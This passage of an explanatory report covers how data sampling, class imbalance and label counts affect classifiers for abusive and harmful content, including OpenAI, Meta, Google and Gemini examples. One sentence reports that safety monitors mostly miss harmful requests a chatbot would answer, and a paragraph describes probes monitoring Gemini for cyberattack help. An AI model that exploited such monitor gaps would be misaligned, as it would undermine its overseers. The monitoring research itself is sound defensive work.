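Two accounts had also written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising these people's style or favourite subjects. Two other research teams had reported good results from adding information about the author, but had tested this only on the same dataset.

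Similar associations appeared in the other focused collections. In Warner's collection, nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, and in Kumar's, common Arabic names were strongly associated with abuse. A classifier trained on either could penalise people for mentioning the groups it was supposed to protect.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest checking which words are most strongly associated with each label. If some of these words are unrelated to abuse, the developer can add random posts containing them, most of which will be clean. Limiting the number of posts per author would reduce the other problem.

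#### Was the sampling to blame?

Besides their sampling, the six datasets differ in their platforms and their definitions of abuse, which the researchers merged into one. The focused collections also contain more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes or sarcasm without any abusive words. Between 33% and 51% of their abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with 65% to 77% in the others. A classifier trained mostly on implicit abuse may therefore do badly on Wikipedia comments. *Implicitly abusive language*, a follow-up position paper, argues that the design of existing datasets makes implicit abuse hard to learn.

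Razo and Kübler removed the difference in sources by sampling the same collection both ways, at random and by topic words. They did this for the Wikipedia comments and for 1.8 million comments from another platform, Civil Comments, drawing 20,000 posts per sample. This table gives F1 for abusive posts only.

| Collection | Random draw | Topic words |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

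Topic sampling lowered the score in both collections, as Wiegand and colleagues had found, but this drop was smaller than the difference between the collections. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than how it is sampled.

They trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, so their experiment shows how hard each sample is to learn but doesn't settle whether focused sampling harms performance elsewhere. It also doesn't change the result of the football test. When they narrowed their search of the Civil Comments to the name "Trump", F1 rose from 28.9 to 38.9. Abusive posts made up more of that sample (13.6% compared with 9.3%), which may explain part of the rise. A developer who looked only at these scores would still prefer the narrower search.

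### Why the test score stays high

Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then have the same gaps, so the test doesn't measure how the classifier handles cases that the collection lacks.

Suppose a keyword search can find 60% of the harmful messages on a service. A classifier trained on its finds catches 90% of messages of that kind but only 20% of the others. A test set from the same search will show a recall of 90%, while the true recall is

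0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

If the developer collects more examples with the same keywords, recall on the findable messages might rise to 95%. Measured recall would then be 95%, but true recall would rise only to 65%. Testing on this collection can't reveal the 20% recall on messages the keywords miss, because the collection contains none of them.

Gaps in the clean examples can also hide false positives. The Waseem dataset contained few harmless tweets about football, so testing was unlikely to show whether the classifier wrongly flagged them. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words that they thought had nothing to do with abuse, F1 on the dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Part of the original score had therefore come from words that reflected how the tweets were collected.

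Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing on a dataset that someone else collected in a different way. This would have exposed the football problem, but it can't reveal gaps that both datasets share. For example, two keyword searches may both miss coded language. A high overall score can also hide poor coverage of the cases that matter most. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that most of the monitors tested ranked harmful requests well overall but caught far fewer of those that the chatbot would have answered.

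### OpenAI's moderation pipeline in 2022

Markov and colleagues wanted one classifier to cover eight categories, including self-harm and hateful threats, but had almost no examples of some of them. Developers call this the cold start problem. They have to look for rare examples by reading at random until they have enough to train a classifier that can help them search.

They began with public datasets and text from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. They prompted GPT-3 using templates with random details, such as the narrator's age and the type of text, to make the examples more varied. Once they had a first classifier, they used it to look for examples in OpenAI's traffic.

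The search went in rounds. The latest classifier scored a large random sample of traffic, and people labelled some of those messages, chosen in three ways:

1. at random, so that part of the data stayed close to real traffic
2. from messages with high scores, which were likely to be harmful
3. from messages with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

This is a form of active learning, in which the current model helps to pick the cases that people label next.

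The team compared this method with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 public examples, and each of three rounds added about 2,000 labelled messages chosen from 500,000.

| Category | Share of random selections | Share of active-learning selections |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight categories | 3.4% | 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

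Active learning also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category, and by up to ten times as much in rare ones. The figures for the rarest categories are rough. If about 6,000 messages were selected at random, 0.03% of them would be only about two threats, so the baseline for the 22-fold increase is very uncertain.

Active learning is much better at finding more of what the classifier already partly recognises than at finding new kinds of failure. If the classifier gives some form of self-harm content a score near zero, selecting examples with high or uncertain scores will miss it. Only random selection can find it, and random selection finds few failures of any kind.

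#### Public examples and real traffic

Markov and colleagues found that labels from OpenAI's own traffic made a large difference to average precision, which is a classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of failures in the test set, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

After training on about 90,000 public examples, the classifier scored 0.063 for self-harm and 0.417 for hateful content on OpenAI's traffic. With another 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled messages from the traffic, it scored 0.621 for self-harm and 0.843 for hateful content. Adding only the synthetic examples raised the self-harm score to just 0.086. Part of the remaining gain may come from having more data, but the public examples were already numerous, and they were mostly shorter than real prompts and followed different definitions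 of harm.

The team also found that unlabelled traffic could partly substitute for labelled traffic. They added 100,000 unlabelled messages from the traffic to the training process and encouraged the classifier to learn features that looked alike in public and real text. With public labels only, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. When the training set already included the labelled traffic, the same method raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

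#### Removing false clues

Like the Waseem classifier, OpenAI's early models learned accidental associations. They flagged the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were harmful. They also gave high hate scores to text with a "#", which was common in the short tweets that made up many of the hateful examples.

To find such clues, the team had a program delete pieces of each flagged training example while the score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving roughly the part that had triggered the flag. The team estimated that 97% of these fragments were unsafe, and reviewed the rest by hand. The estimate relied on other companies' classifiers and on keyword lists, so the team could have missed false clues those tools shared.

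Staff red teamers found other mistakes, such as a high hate score for "I hate black cats!" The team responded with synthetic sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects. Neither the insult nor the name of the group was then enough to predict the label, so the classifier had to learn the combination. The team also changed the mix of sources in its training data so that a text's style would reveal less about its label.

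### How classifiers do on real traffic

Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available hate-speech classifiers on the random tweets in *HateDay*, on a 10% sample of existing academic datasets, and on short test cases written to probe known weaknesses. Average precision was 87.2% on the test cases, 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on the random tweets.

These figures overstate the effect of poor coverage, because average precision falls when failures are rarer. A score of 9.4% is still about 13 times what guessing would achieve at a prevalence of 0.7%. But moderators have to work at the real prevalence. To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public classifiers, they would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets.

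Tonneau and colleagues provide better evidence about coverage by comparing the 12 languages and countries. They measured how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched the targets in real tweets. Political hate, for instance, was often scarce in the datasets but made up as much as 66% of hate speech in German tweets. Classifiers did better where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples was not significantly correlated with performance (−0.47).

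This supports the idea that coverage can matter more than quantity, although there are only 12 data points and other differences could contribute. For example, India had a close match and some of the best results, but it also had the highest prevalence of hate speech (1.7%), which by itself raises average precision.

Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison for detectors of health advice in chatbot output. They trained the same model in four ways, then tested each version on a benchmark of 402 texts, 60% of which contained advice, and on IBM's 5,000 samples of real traffic.

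| Training data | Accuracy on the benchmark | False-positive rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Academic datasets | 81.3% | 3.88% |
| Synthetic text | 82.1% | 2.46% |
| Academic data with synthetic irrelevant text | 75.6% | 0.70% |
| The same mixture, then more synthetic health text | 85.3% | 2.86% |

The version that did worst on the benchmark raised by far the fewest false alarms in practice. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this was because it had seen the widest range of text. Another possible explanation is that it flagged less text overall. Its published accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it missed about three of the eight real cases of advice, while the version that did best on the benchmark missed none. The traffic sample is good evidence about false alarms, but with only eight real cases it is very weak evidence about recall. It also came from a single period.

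In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind prepared to monitor its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. Existing designs had trouble generalizing from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed training data from varied sources to work on multi-turn conversations and red teamers' attacks.

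## How class balance sets the number of examples and reviews

A developer who asks how many examples a classifier needs could mean any of three counts:

- the failures it needs for training
- the reviews people must carry out to find those failures
- the further failures needed for testing, to measure how many the classifier misses

The total number of examples is easy to confuse with the number that have the outcome. In *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, the researchers planned for ten patients per variable in their model, which they acknowledge was a mistake. The rule they were following requires ten patients with the outcome per variable. Of their 115 patients, only 18 had lost enough muscle to count as having the outcome, or three for each of the model's six variables.

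### Reviews needed to find failures

If reviewers pick cases at random, finding *n* failures takes on average

reviews = *n* ÷ prevalence

Finding 300 failures takes 6,000 reviews at a prevalence of 5%, and 750,000 at 0.04%, the rate at which OpenAI found self-harm prompts in its traffic. At one message a minute, 750,000 reviews would take one person about seven working years. If reviewers notice only 80% of the failures they read, they would need 937,500 reviews instead.

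Focused searching greatly reduces this number. At the 1.85% rate that OpenAI reached for self-harm with active learning, finding 300 examples would take about 16,000 reviews. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) similarly reduced the reviews needed to build a classifier that flags unsafe requests to AI systems in Taiwan. They started with 21,012 different messages to a Taiwanese chatbot and used two existing moderation tools to pick 930 for people to read. Of these, 48 were unsafe. Finding that many by reading messages at random would have taken more than 20 times as many reviews, unless the tools missed a lot of unsafe messages. Nobody knows whether they did, because people didn't read the other 20,082.

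### Why the number of failures limits training

A classifier scores a message by judging whether the message's features are more typical of failures or of clean messages. It has to learn about both kinds from examples, and when failures are rare, it runs out of examples of failures first.

Suppose a word appears in 4% of failures and 2% of clean messages, so it is twice as common among failures. A training set with 300 failures will contain about 12 with the word, and that count has a typical error of about 29% (√12 ÷ 12). The next table shows the error in the estimated ratio between the two rates.

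| Failures | Clean messages | Failures with the word | Clean messages with the word | Typical error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 12 | 60 | 32% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 12 | 600 | 29% |
| 1,200 | 3,000 | 48 | 60 | 19% |

Going from 300 to 3,000 clean messages helps a lot, but another 27,000 hardly matter. The error can't fall below 29% without more failures.

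Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a more general version. They measure a classifier's excess error, meaning how much more often it is wrong than the best possible classifier would be. For any training method, there is some problem on which the excess error is at least

1 ÷ (600 × *n*^(1/3))

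where *n* is the number of examples of the rarer kind. The number of common examples doesn't appear in the formula, so even an unlimited supply would not remove this limit.

They also show that a simple method comes within a constant factor of it. The method first undersamples, discarding common examples at random until both kinds are equally numerous. It then divides the range of the feature into about *n*^(1/3) bins and gives each bin the label of most of its examples. So in the worst case, using the discarded examples more cleverly gains at most a constant factor. Halving the excess error at this rate takes eight times as many failures.

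The proof makes the strong assumptions that there is a single feature with values between 0 and 1 and that the share of each kind of example changes only gradually along it. The result is for the hardest problems of this type, so a method that exploits further regularity in the data can do better. The formula is useful for showing which count matters, but for 300 failures it gives a minimum excess error of only about 0.025%, which is far too small to help plan a collection. The theorem also assumes that half the test cases are failures, so it doesn't cover precision when failures are rare.

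Chatterji and colleagues tested the idea on photographs, starting with 2,500 of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about 6%, while adding only cats made little difference or lowered it. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than 2% better than adding only dogs.

Discarding data can still reduce accuracy in practice. Chatterji and colleagues also compiled results for undersampling and the best competing method on six datasets, using accuracy on the group the classifier served worst for some of them. On online comments, undersampling scored 71.8% and the best competing method scored 72.0%. On pairs of sentences whose logical relation the classifier had to identify, the scores were 68.9% and 78.0%.

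#### Rules for logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest common classifier that produces a score. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant, the intercept. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of failure:

log odds = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, shows that when failures are rare, the variance of the estimated coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of failures. A million cases with 300 failures therefore give about as precise estimates as 10,000 cases with 300 failures. A developer can discard most of the clean cases with almost no loss of precision, as long as many more clean cases than failures remain. Keeping only as many clean cases as failures makes the estimates less precise. Repeating the failures (oversampling) adds no information and can also reduce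 precision.

Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb that logistic regression needs ten "events" per variable, where an event is a case from the smaller class, here usually a failure. By this rule, a model with 20 features would need 200 failures, however common failures are.

Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) argue in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* that the evidence for this rule is weak. Three well-known simulation studies had disagreed about it. One supported ten events per variable, another found severe problems mainly between two and four, and the third found substantial problems even above ten. To find out why the results differed, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 465 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets in each.

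Part of the answer was "separation", which occurs when some combination of features perfectly divides the failures from the clean cases in a small dataset. The best-fitting coefficients are then infinite, and software stops at an arbitrary large number. The earlier studies had detected and removed such datasets in different ways, and a few of these datasets could dominate the results. The number of failures needed also depended on the total sample size and the strength of the features. With six to ten failures per variable, ordinary fitting exaggerated a coefficient by 8.4% on average. Firth's correction, a standard adjustment that penalises extreme coefficients, reduced this to 0.4%, so a better fitting method can sometimes replace extra failures.

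Newer formulas start from how well the model should perform. One of them, due to Riley and colleagues, is

cases needed = *P* ÷ [(*S* − 1) × ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)]

*P* is the number of coefficients, *R*² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model should explain, and *S* measures how well the coefficients should hold up on new cases, with 1 meaning no overfitting. *Development and validation of a prognostic model*, which predicts long COVID, uses *P* = 12, *R*² = 0.15 and *S* = 0.932, for which the formula gives 1,006 patients. About 22% had the outcome, so 1,006 patients would include 222 events, or 18 per coefficient.

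*An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* reports that models built with the sample size from one such formula met their target on average, but individual models strayed much further from it when they had fewer than ten features. The formula gives a small sample size when there are few features, so chance differences between samples affect each model more.

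None of these rules carries over to a fine-tuned language model. Even a small one has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, so requiring ten failures for each would take hundreds of millions of failures, yet fine-tuning can work with a few hundred. Developers have to rely on experiments instead.

### Correcting the scores after changing the balance

A developer who discards clean examples makes failures look more common than they are, and the classifier's scores become too high. If *t* is the share of failures in the training set and π is the prevalence, the correction is

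corrected odds = odds from the score × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [*t*/(1 − *t*)]

If half the training set is failures and the prevalence is 0.04%, the correction multiplies the odds of failure by about 0.0004. A message with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 before the correction and 0.0036 to 1 after it, or about a 0.36% chance of being a failure. A message would need a score of about 0.9996 to have an even chance.

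Wang gives the same correction in another form. If the developer keeps every failure and a random share *k* of the clean cases, the correction adds log *k* to the intercept and doesn't change the other coefficients. The usual alternative is to weight each remaining clean case by 1/*k* during training. Wang proves that correcting the intercept is at least as precise as weighting.

The correction changes every score but keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't help a classifier tell failures from clean cases. A developer who only wants to flag the highest-scoring 1% of messages doesn't need it. It matters when someone reads a score as a probability or uses a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

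It also assumes that the training failures are typical of all failures, and that the clean examples are typical of all clean cases. A keyword search breaks this assumption because it changes which failures appear as well as how many. In the earlier example, inspectors followed suspicion in only one of two regions, so using a single multiplier for both would leave the false difference between them.

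### Precision when failures are rare

Precision follows from recall *R*, the false-positive rate *F* and the prevalence π. A share *R*π of all cases are failures that the classifier flags, and a share *F*(1 − π) are clean cases that it flags by mistake. Therefore

precision = *R*π ÷ [*R*π + *F*(1 − π)]

At a prevalence of 0.04%, a million messages contain 400 failures. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 360 of them, along with 9,996 clean messages, so its precision is only 3.5%. The table gives the precision for other prevalences and false-positive rates, all with 90% recall.

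| Prevalence | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.036% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 96% |
| 0.04% | 3.5% | 26% | 50% |

At a prevalence of 0.04%, a classifier can wrongly flag only about one clean message in 2,800, a false-positive rate of about 0.036%, if it is to reach 50% precision. Better recall would barely help, because even a classifier that caught every failure would have a precision below 4% if its false-positive rate were 1%.

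The theorem by Chatterji and colleagues weights mistakes on failures and clean cases equally. But in a stream of a million messages containing 400 failures, an extra percentage point of recall catches four more failures, while an extra percentage point of false positives produces 9,996 more false alarms. To reduce false alarms without losing recall, a classifier has to learn about the clean messages that look most like failures, which makes those messages more valuable as training examples.

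A classifier learns little from random clean messages about the few that resemble harmful content. Suppose 1% of clean messages closely resemble self-harm content, such as news reports about suicide or questions from worried relatives. A training set with 300 random clean messages will contain about three of them. If all the false alarms come from this group, the classifier can flag at most 3.6% of it and still reach a false-positive rate of 0.036%. Learning to do that probably takes many more than three examples. A developer could get 300 such examples by adding 30,000 random clean messages or by looking for them deliberately, as OpenAI did after its classifier gave a high hate score to a sentence about black cats.

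The number of failures limits what a classifier can learn about failures, but a large supply of clean examples still helps if some lie close to the boundary. If the developer deliberately chooses such examples, the clean cases in the training set are no longer a random sample, and the score correction above no longer holds. The developer then needs a random sample of traffic to interpret the scores.

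### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a classifier catches all 60 failures in a test set. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of this would be (1 − *m*)^60, which equals 5% when *m* is about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When a test has no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, so showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures.

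The uncertainty is larger when the classifier misses some failures. If it catches 54 of 60, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. If it catches 270 of 300, the measured recall is the same, but the interval is 86% to 93%.

The failures used to train a classifier can't also be used to test it, because it may have memorised them. The long COVID researchers calculated that they needed another 988 patients to test their model, nearly as many as they needed to build it. The number needed depends on the measure and the classifier. According to *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, measuring how well a model ranks cases takes fewer events when the model is strong.

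Testing can take more reviews than training. A developer can find training failures through a focused search, but the test failures should come from a random sample, or the test will have the same gaps as the search. At a prevalence of 0.04%, finding 60 failures by random sampling takes 150,000 reviews. That is about nine times the 16,000 reviews needed to find 300 training failures at the rate OpenAI achieved with active learning.

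Measuring the false-positive rate takes much less reviewing, since nearly every random message is clean. By the same approximation, about 8,300 clean messages with no false positives would show that the rate is below 0.036%. A test with 500 clean messages can't show this, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

### Experiments with different balances

#### Abusive posts in 2022

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, tested how few labels a small pretrained language model needed to recognise abusive posts. They used two of the datasets discussed earlier, the Wikipedia comments and Founta's tweets. From each dataset they made three pools of 20,000 posts, of which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They first trained the model on 20 labelled posts, chosen with the help of keywords. In each later round, they added labels for the 50 posts the model classified with the least confidence,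 up to a total of about 2,000.

The researchers used the same averaged F1 as Wiegand and colleagues, and compared each result with the same model trained on all 20,000 labels.

| Pool | F1 with 20,000 labels | Best F1 with up to 2,000 chosen labels | Labels needed for 90% of the 20,000-label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50% abuse | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 10% abuse | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
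| Wikipedia, 5% abuse | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |
| Tweets, 50% abuse | 0.939 | 0.938 | 170 |
| Tweets, 10% abuse | 0.904 | 0.902 | 220 |
| Tweets, 5% abuse | 0.844 | 0.856 | 300 |

For the Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, Kirk and colleagues report that 300 chosen labels were enough to beat the model trained on all 20,000. This is probably because the model used to choose them tended to select abusive comments, which made its training set more balanced. The comparison also somewhat favours the chosen labels, because it uses the best of about 40 rounds.

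The table counts all reviewed posts, only some of which are failures. A balanced set of 300 would have about 150 abusive posts. Random selection didn't do much worse on the Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse, where it needed only 100 to 150 more labels to reach the 90% mark. The comments it selected would have included perhaps 15 to 20 abusive ones, plus any among the first 20 posts.

However, 90% of this F1 is a lenient target. The score is an average of F1 for clean comments and F1 for abusive ones. At 5% abuse, a model that called every comment clean would score 0.49, because its F1 for clean comments would be almost perfect. If F1 for clean comments was about 0.975 throughout, then F1 for abusive comments was about 0.64 with all 20,000 labels and about 0.48 at the 90% mark, which is about three-quarters as high.

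The method also needs some failures to start from. When the first 20 posts were chosen at random, every run on the Wikipedia comments with 5% abuse failed, and so did a third of the runs with 10%. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a pool of 20,000 would contain only about eight failures. Kirk and colleagues caution that the abuse in both datasets is mostly explicit, which may make it easier to learn from few examples.

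#### Training without labels

Class balance can affect even methods that use no labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. A language model processed each solution twice, once followed by a claim that it was right and once by a claim that it was wrong. The probes learned from the difference in the model's internal activity between the two cases, without being told which claim was true.

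Two of the standard methods did at least as well when all the training solutions were incorrect as when half were. They did significantly worse when all the solutions were correct. The researchers had expected both extremes to hurt performance and don't have a firm explanation for why only one did. If incorrect solutions are the failures, developers usually face the harmful extreme, with plenty of clean examples and hardly any failures. The result comes from one kind of problem, and the researchers still used labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "correct".

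#### A natural balance against an even one

Chu and colleagues trained one version of their Taiwanese classifier on 16,267 messages, 7.2% of them unsafe, and another on an evenly balanced set of 2,336. Both sets contained about 1,168 unsafe messages, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of adding about 14,000 safe ones. They trained a third version on an evenly balanced set without computer-generated examples, which left about 535 unsafe messages.

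| Training set | Unsafe messages | Recall | False-positive rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% unsafe | 1,168 | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 1,168 | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.950 |
| Balanced, nothing generated | 535 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 0.952 |

The false alarm rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2% with the extra clean messages. The test set had only 532 clean messages, so this is a drop from five false alarms to one, which could easily be chance.

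Part of it may also come from the threshold. By the correction formula, a message that scores 0.5 after balanced training should score about 0.07 after training at 7.2%. Using the same threshold for both versions therefore makes the balanced one flag more messages, both safe and unsafe, which fits its higher recall and false-positive rate. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, and the two versions differed by only 0.02 on that measure. More than doubling the number of unsafe messages, from 535 to 1,168, barely changed average precision, although the added messages were all computer-generated.

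The 7.2% that Chu and colleagues describe as the natural rate resulted from their own choices. Nearly half of the unsafe messages were computer-generated, and most of the rest came from an online forum. In the chatbot log, people found 48 unsafe messages among 21,012, or 0.23%. People had labelled at most 1,850 of the 16,832 clean examples, and the rest were messages that the automatic tools had scored as low in toxicity. Such messages are probably easy to recognise as clean, so the false-positive rate could be higher on real traffic. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, precision would fall from 99.2% on the test set to about 17% at a prevalence of 0.04%.

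#### Six ways to handle imbalance

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared ways of training on unbalanced data. Seven language models answered about 6,000 prompts, and another model judged 3.7% of the answers harmful. The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers to spot the harmful answers and tried six strategies for each:

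- ordinary training
- weighted loss, in which mistakes on harmful answers count more
- oversampling
- undersampling
- weighted oversampling, which combines repetition and weights
- focal loss, in which answers that the classifier already gets right count less

Oversampling worked best for two classifiers, and ordinary training, weighted loss and focal loss for one each. Undersampling was never best, although it would be a strong choice in the worst case that Chatterji and colleagues analysed. It discards clean answers, which may have removed useful examples near the boundary, but this can't be confirmed because Mishra and colleagues published scores only for the best strategy for each classifier.

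The differences may also have been small. The researchers chose the winners mainly by recall on a set with about 190 harmful answers, where a recall of 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points. They write that ordinary training works poorly at this imbalance, but it won for one of the classifiers. The number of harmful answers also overstates the variety in the data, since all 1,535 came from 509 prompts.

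The best classifier had a recall of 87.6% and a precision of 74.9% on a test set in which 3.6% of the answers were harmful. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. At a prevalence of 0.04%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%.

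## How many labelled failures different training methods need

Developers have trained harmful-content classifiers on anywhere from a few dozen to more than a hundred thousand labelled examples. According to *GSPR* (2025), which presents a competing classifier, GuardReasoner was trained on more than 127,000 examples and RSafe on about 10,000, an average of roughly 550 for each of 18 safety policies. At Meta, a classifier trained on 61 examples did as well as one trained on 677. The small model in Kirk and colleagues' experiment came close to its best score with 170 to 300 examples.

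These numbers are hard to compare because they don't show how many of the examples were failures or what else the classifier learned from, such as a written policy, machine-written examples or a large model's pretraining.

### Expert labels for the most confusing ads

The Google Ads team uses language models to find content that breaks its policies, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of its ads. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe how the team chooses which ads its experts should label:

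1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads.
2. A program groups similar ads into clusters, separately for those the model called clickbait and those it called benign.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program picks pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels. The model is probably wrong about one ad in many of these pairs. If there are too many pairs, the program favours those that cover more of the pool.
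4. Experts label the chosen ads. A random part of their labels goes into fine-tuning the model, and the rest into testing it.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round, and the process stops when its agreement with the experts no longer improves.

Krause and Chang measured agreement because even experts disagree about some ads, which leaves no certain answer to score against. Two people who label at random will also agree on some ads by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

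kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If a model and an expert each call 40% of ads clickbait, they will agree on 52% of ads by chance (0.4² + 0.6²). A kappa of 0.56 then means they agree on 79% of ads, and a kappa of 0.36 means they agree on 69%.

The team tried the method on an easier and a harder task, using models with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers.

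| Task | Model | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with curated expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The curated training sets had about 250 labels for the harder task and 400 or 450 for the easier one (Krause and Chang give both figures). The larger model improved on both tasks but stayed well below the level of agreement between experts. The smaller model did as poorly as before, but with far fewer labels.

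The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. In their experiments, the reduction was about 220-fold to 400-fold.

The reduction in failures was smaller still. About 40% of the curated examples were positive, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. On the harder task, the number of failures therefore fell 50-fold, from about 5,000 to about 100, while the number of clean examples fell from 95,000 to 150. Curation removed mostly ordinary clean ads, which add little once they greatly outnumber the failures.

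The expert labels were also more accurate than those from crowd workers, whose kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Selection, class balance and label quality changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Training on 250 randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have helped to separate their effects. Krause and Chang report that, in their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa with each other is above 0.8, although the harder task improved with a kappa of 0.78.

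#### How far the test can be trusted

The test favoured the curated models because it used the same kind of borderline ads they were trained on, with the same 40% share of failures. The crowd-trained models had learned from data with only 5% failures, so they would tend to flag too few ads in such a test. A different threshold might therefore remove part of the gap, as with the Taiwanese classifiers.

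The test sets were also small. With about 150 test ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so chance could explain much of the gain on the harder task. The gain on the easier task is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Even a perfect score on these ads would be weak evidence about recall across all ads, because the method can miss any form of clickbait that the starting model confidently labels benign. OpenAI's active learning has the same weakness.

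### Rewarding a model for good decisions

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) looked for a way to get more out of each expert label, because such labels are scarce. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

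The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce the label for each example. Liu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Their model reads the policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether the content breaks the policy. It makes several attempts at each example, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The size of the push depends on

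advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one labelled example, earning 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. If six attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong one −1.73. The model learns from eight lines of reasoning with a single label, which may be why it needs fewer labels.

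The researchers tested this on three moderation tasks, using an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 661 examples for one task and 200 for another. They report that this often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning added 5 to 15 percentage points of recall at 90% precision when they had already fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples, and less when they had fine-tuned it on tens of thousands.

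The model needed feedback on its reasoning as well as correct labels. When the reward depended on the final decision, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it began to skip the reasoning. The researchers therefore also rewarded explanations of a suitable length and format, and had another language model or human annotators judge whether the reasoning followed the policy. Judging the reasoning raised F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61. The count of labelled examples doesn't include this extra supervision.

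Batch size, the number of samples the model processes between updates, also affected recall. On the same task, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with a batch size of 128 and 0.81 with a batch size of 1,024. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model needed more labels.

#### Choosing the examples on which a model disagrees with itself

The advantage formula also suggests which examples to label. If every attempt at an example earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for examples on which the model gave different answers at different times. They ran a model six times on each example, with varying amounts of randomness, and sorted the examples into three groups:

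- easy, if all six answers were correct
- hard, if all six were wrong
- disagreement, if the answers differed

They then trained on different combinations.

| Examples used | Stated number | F1 | Interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.89 |
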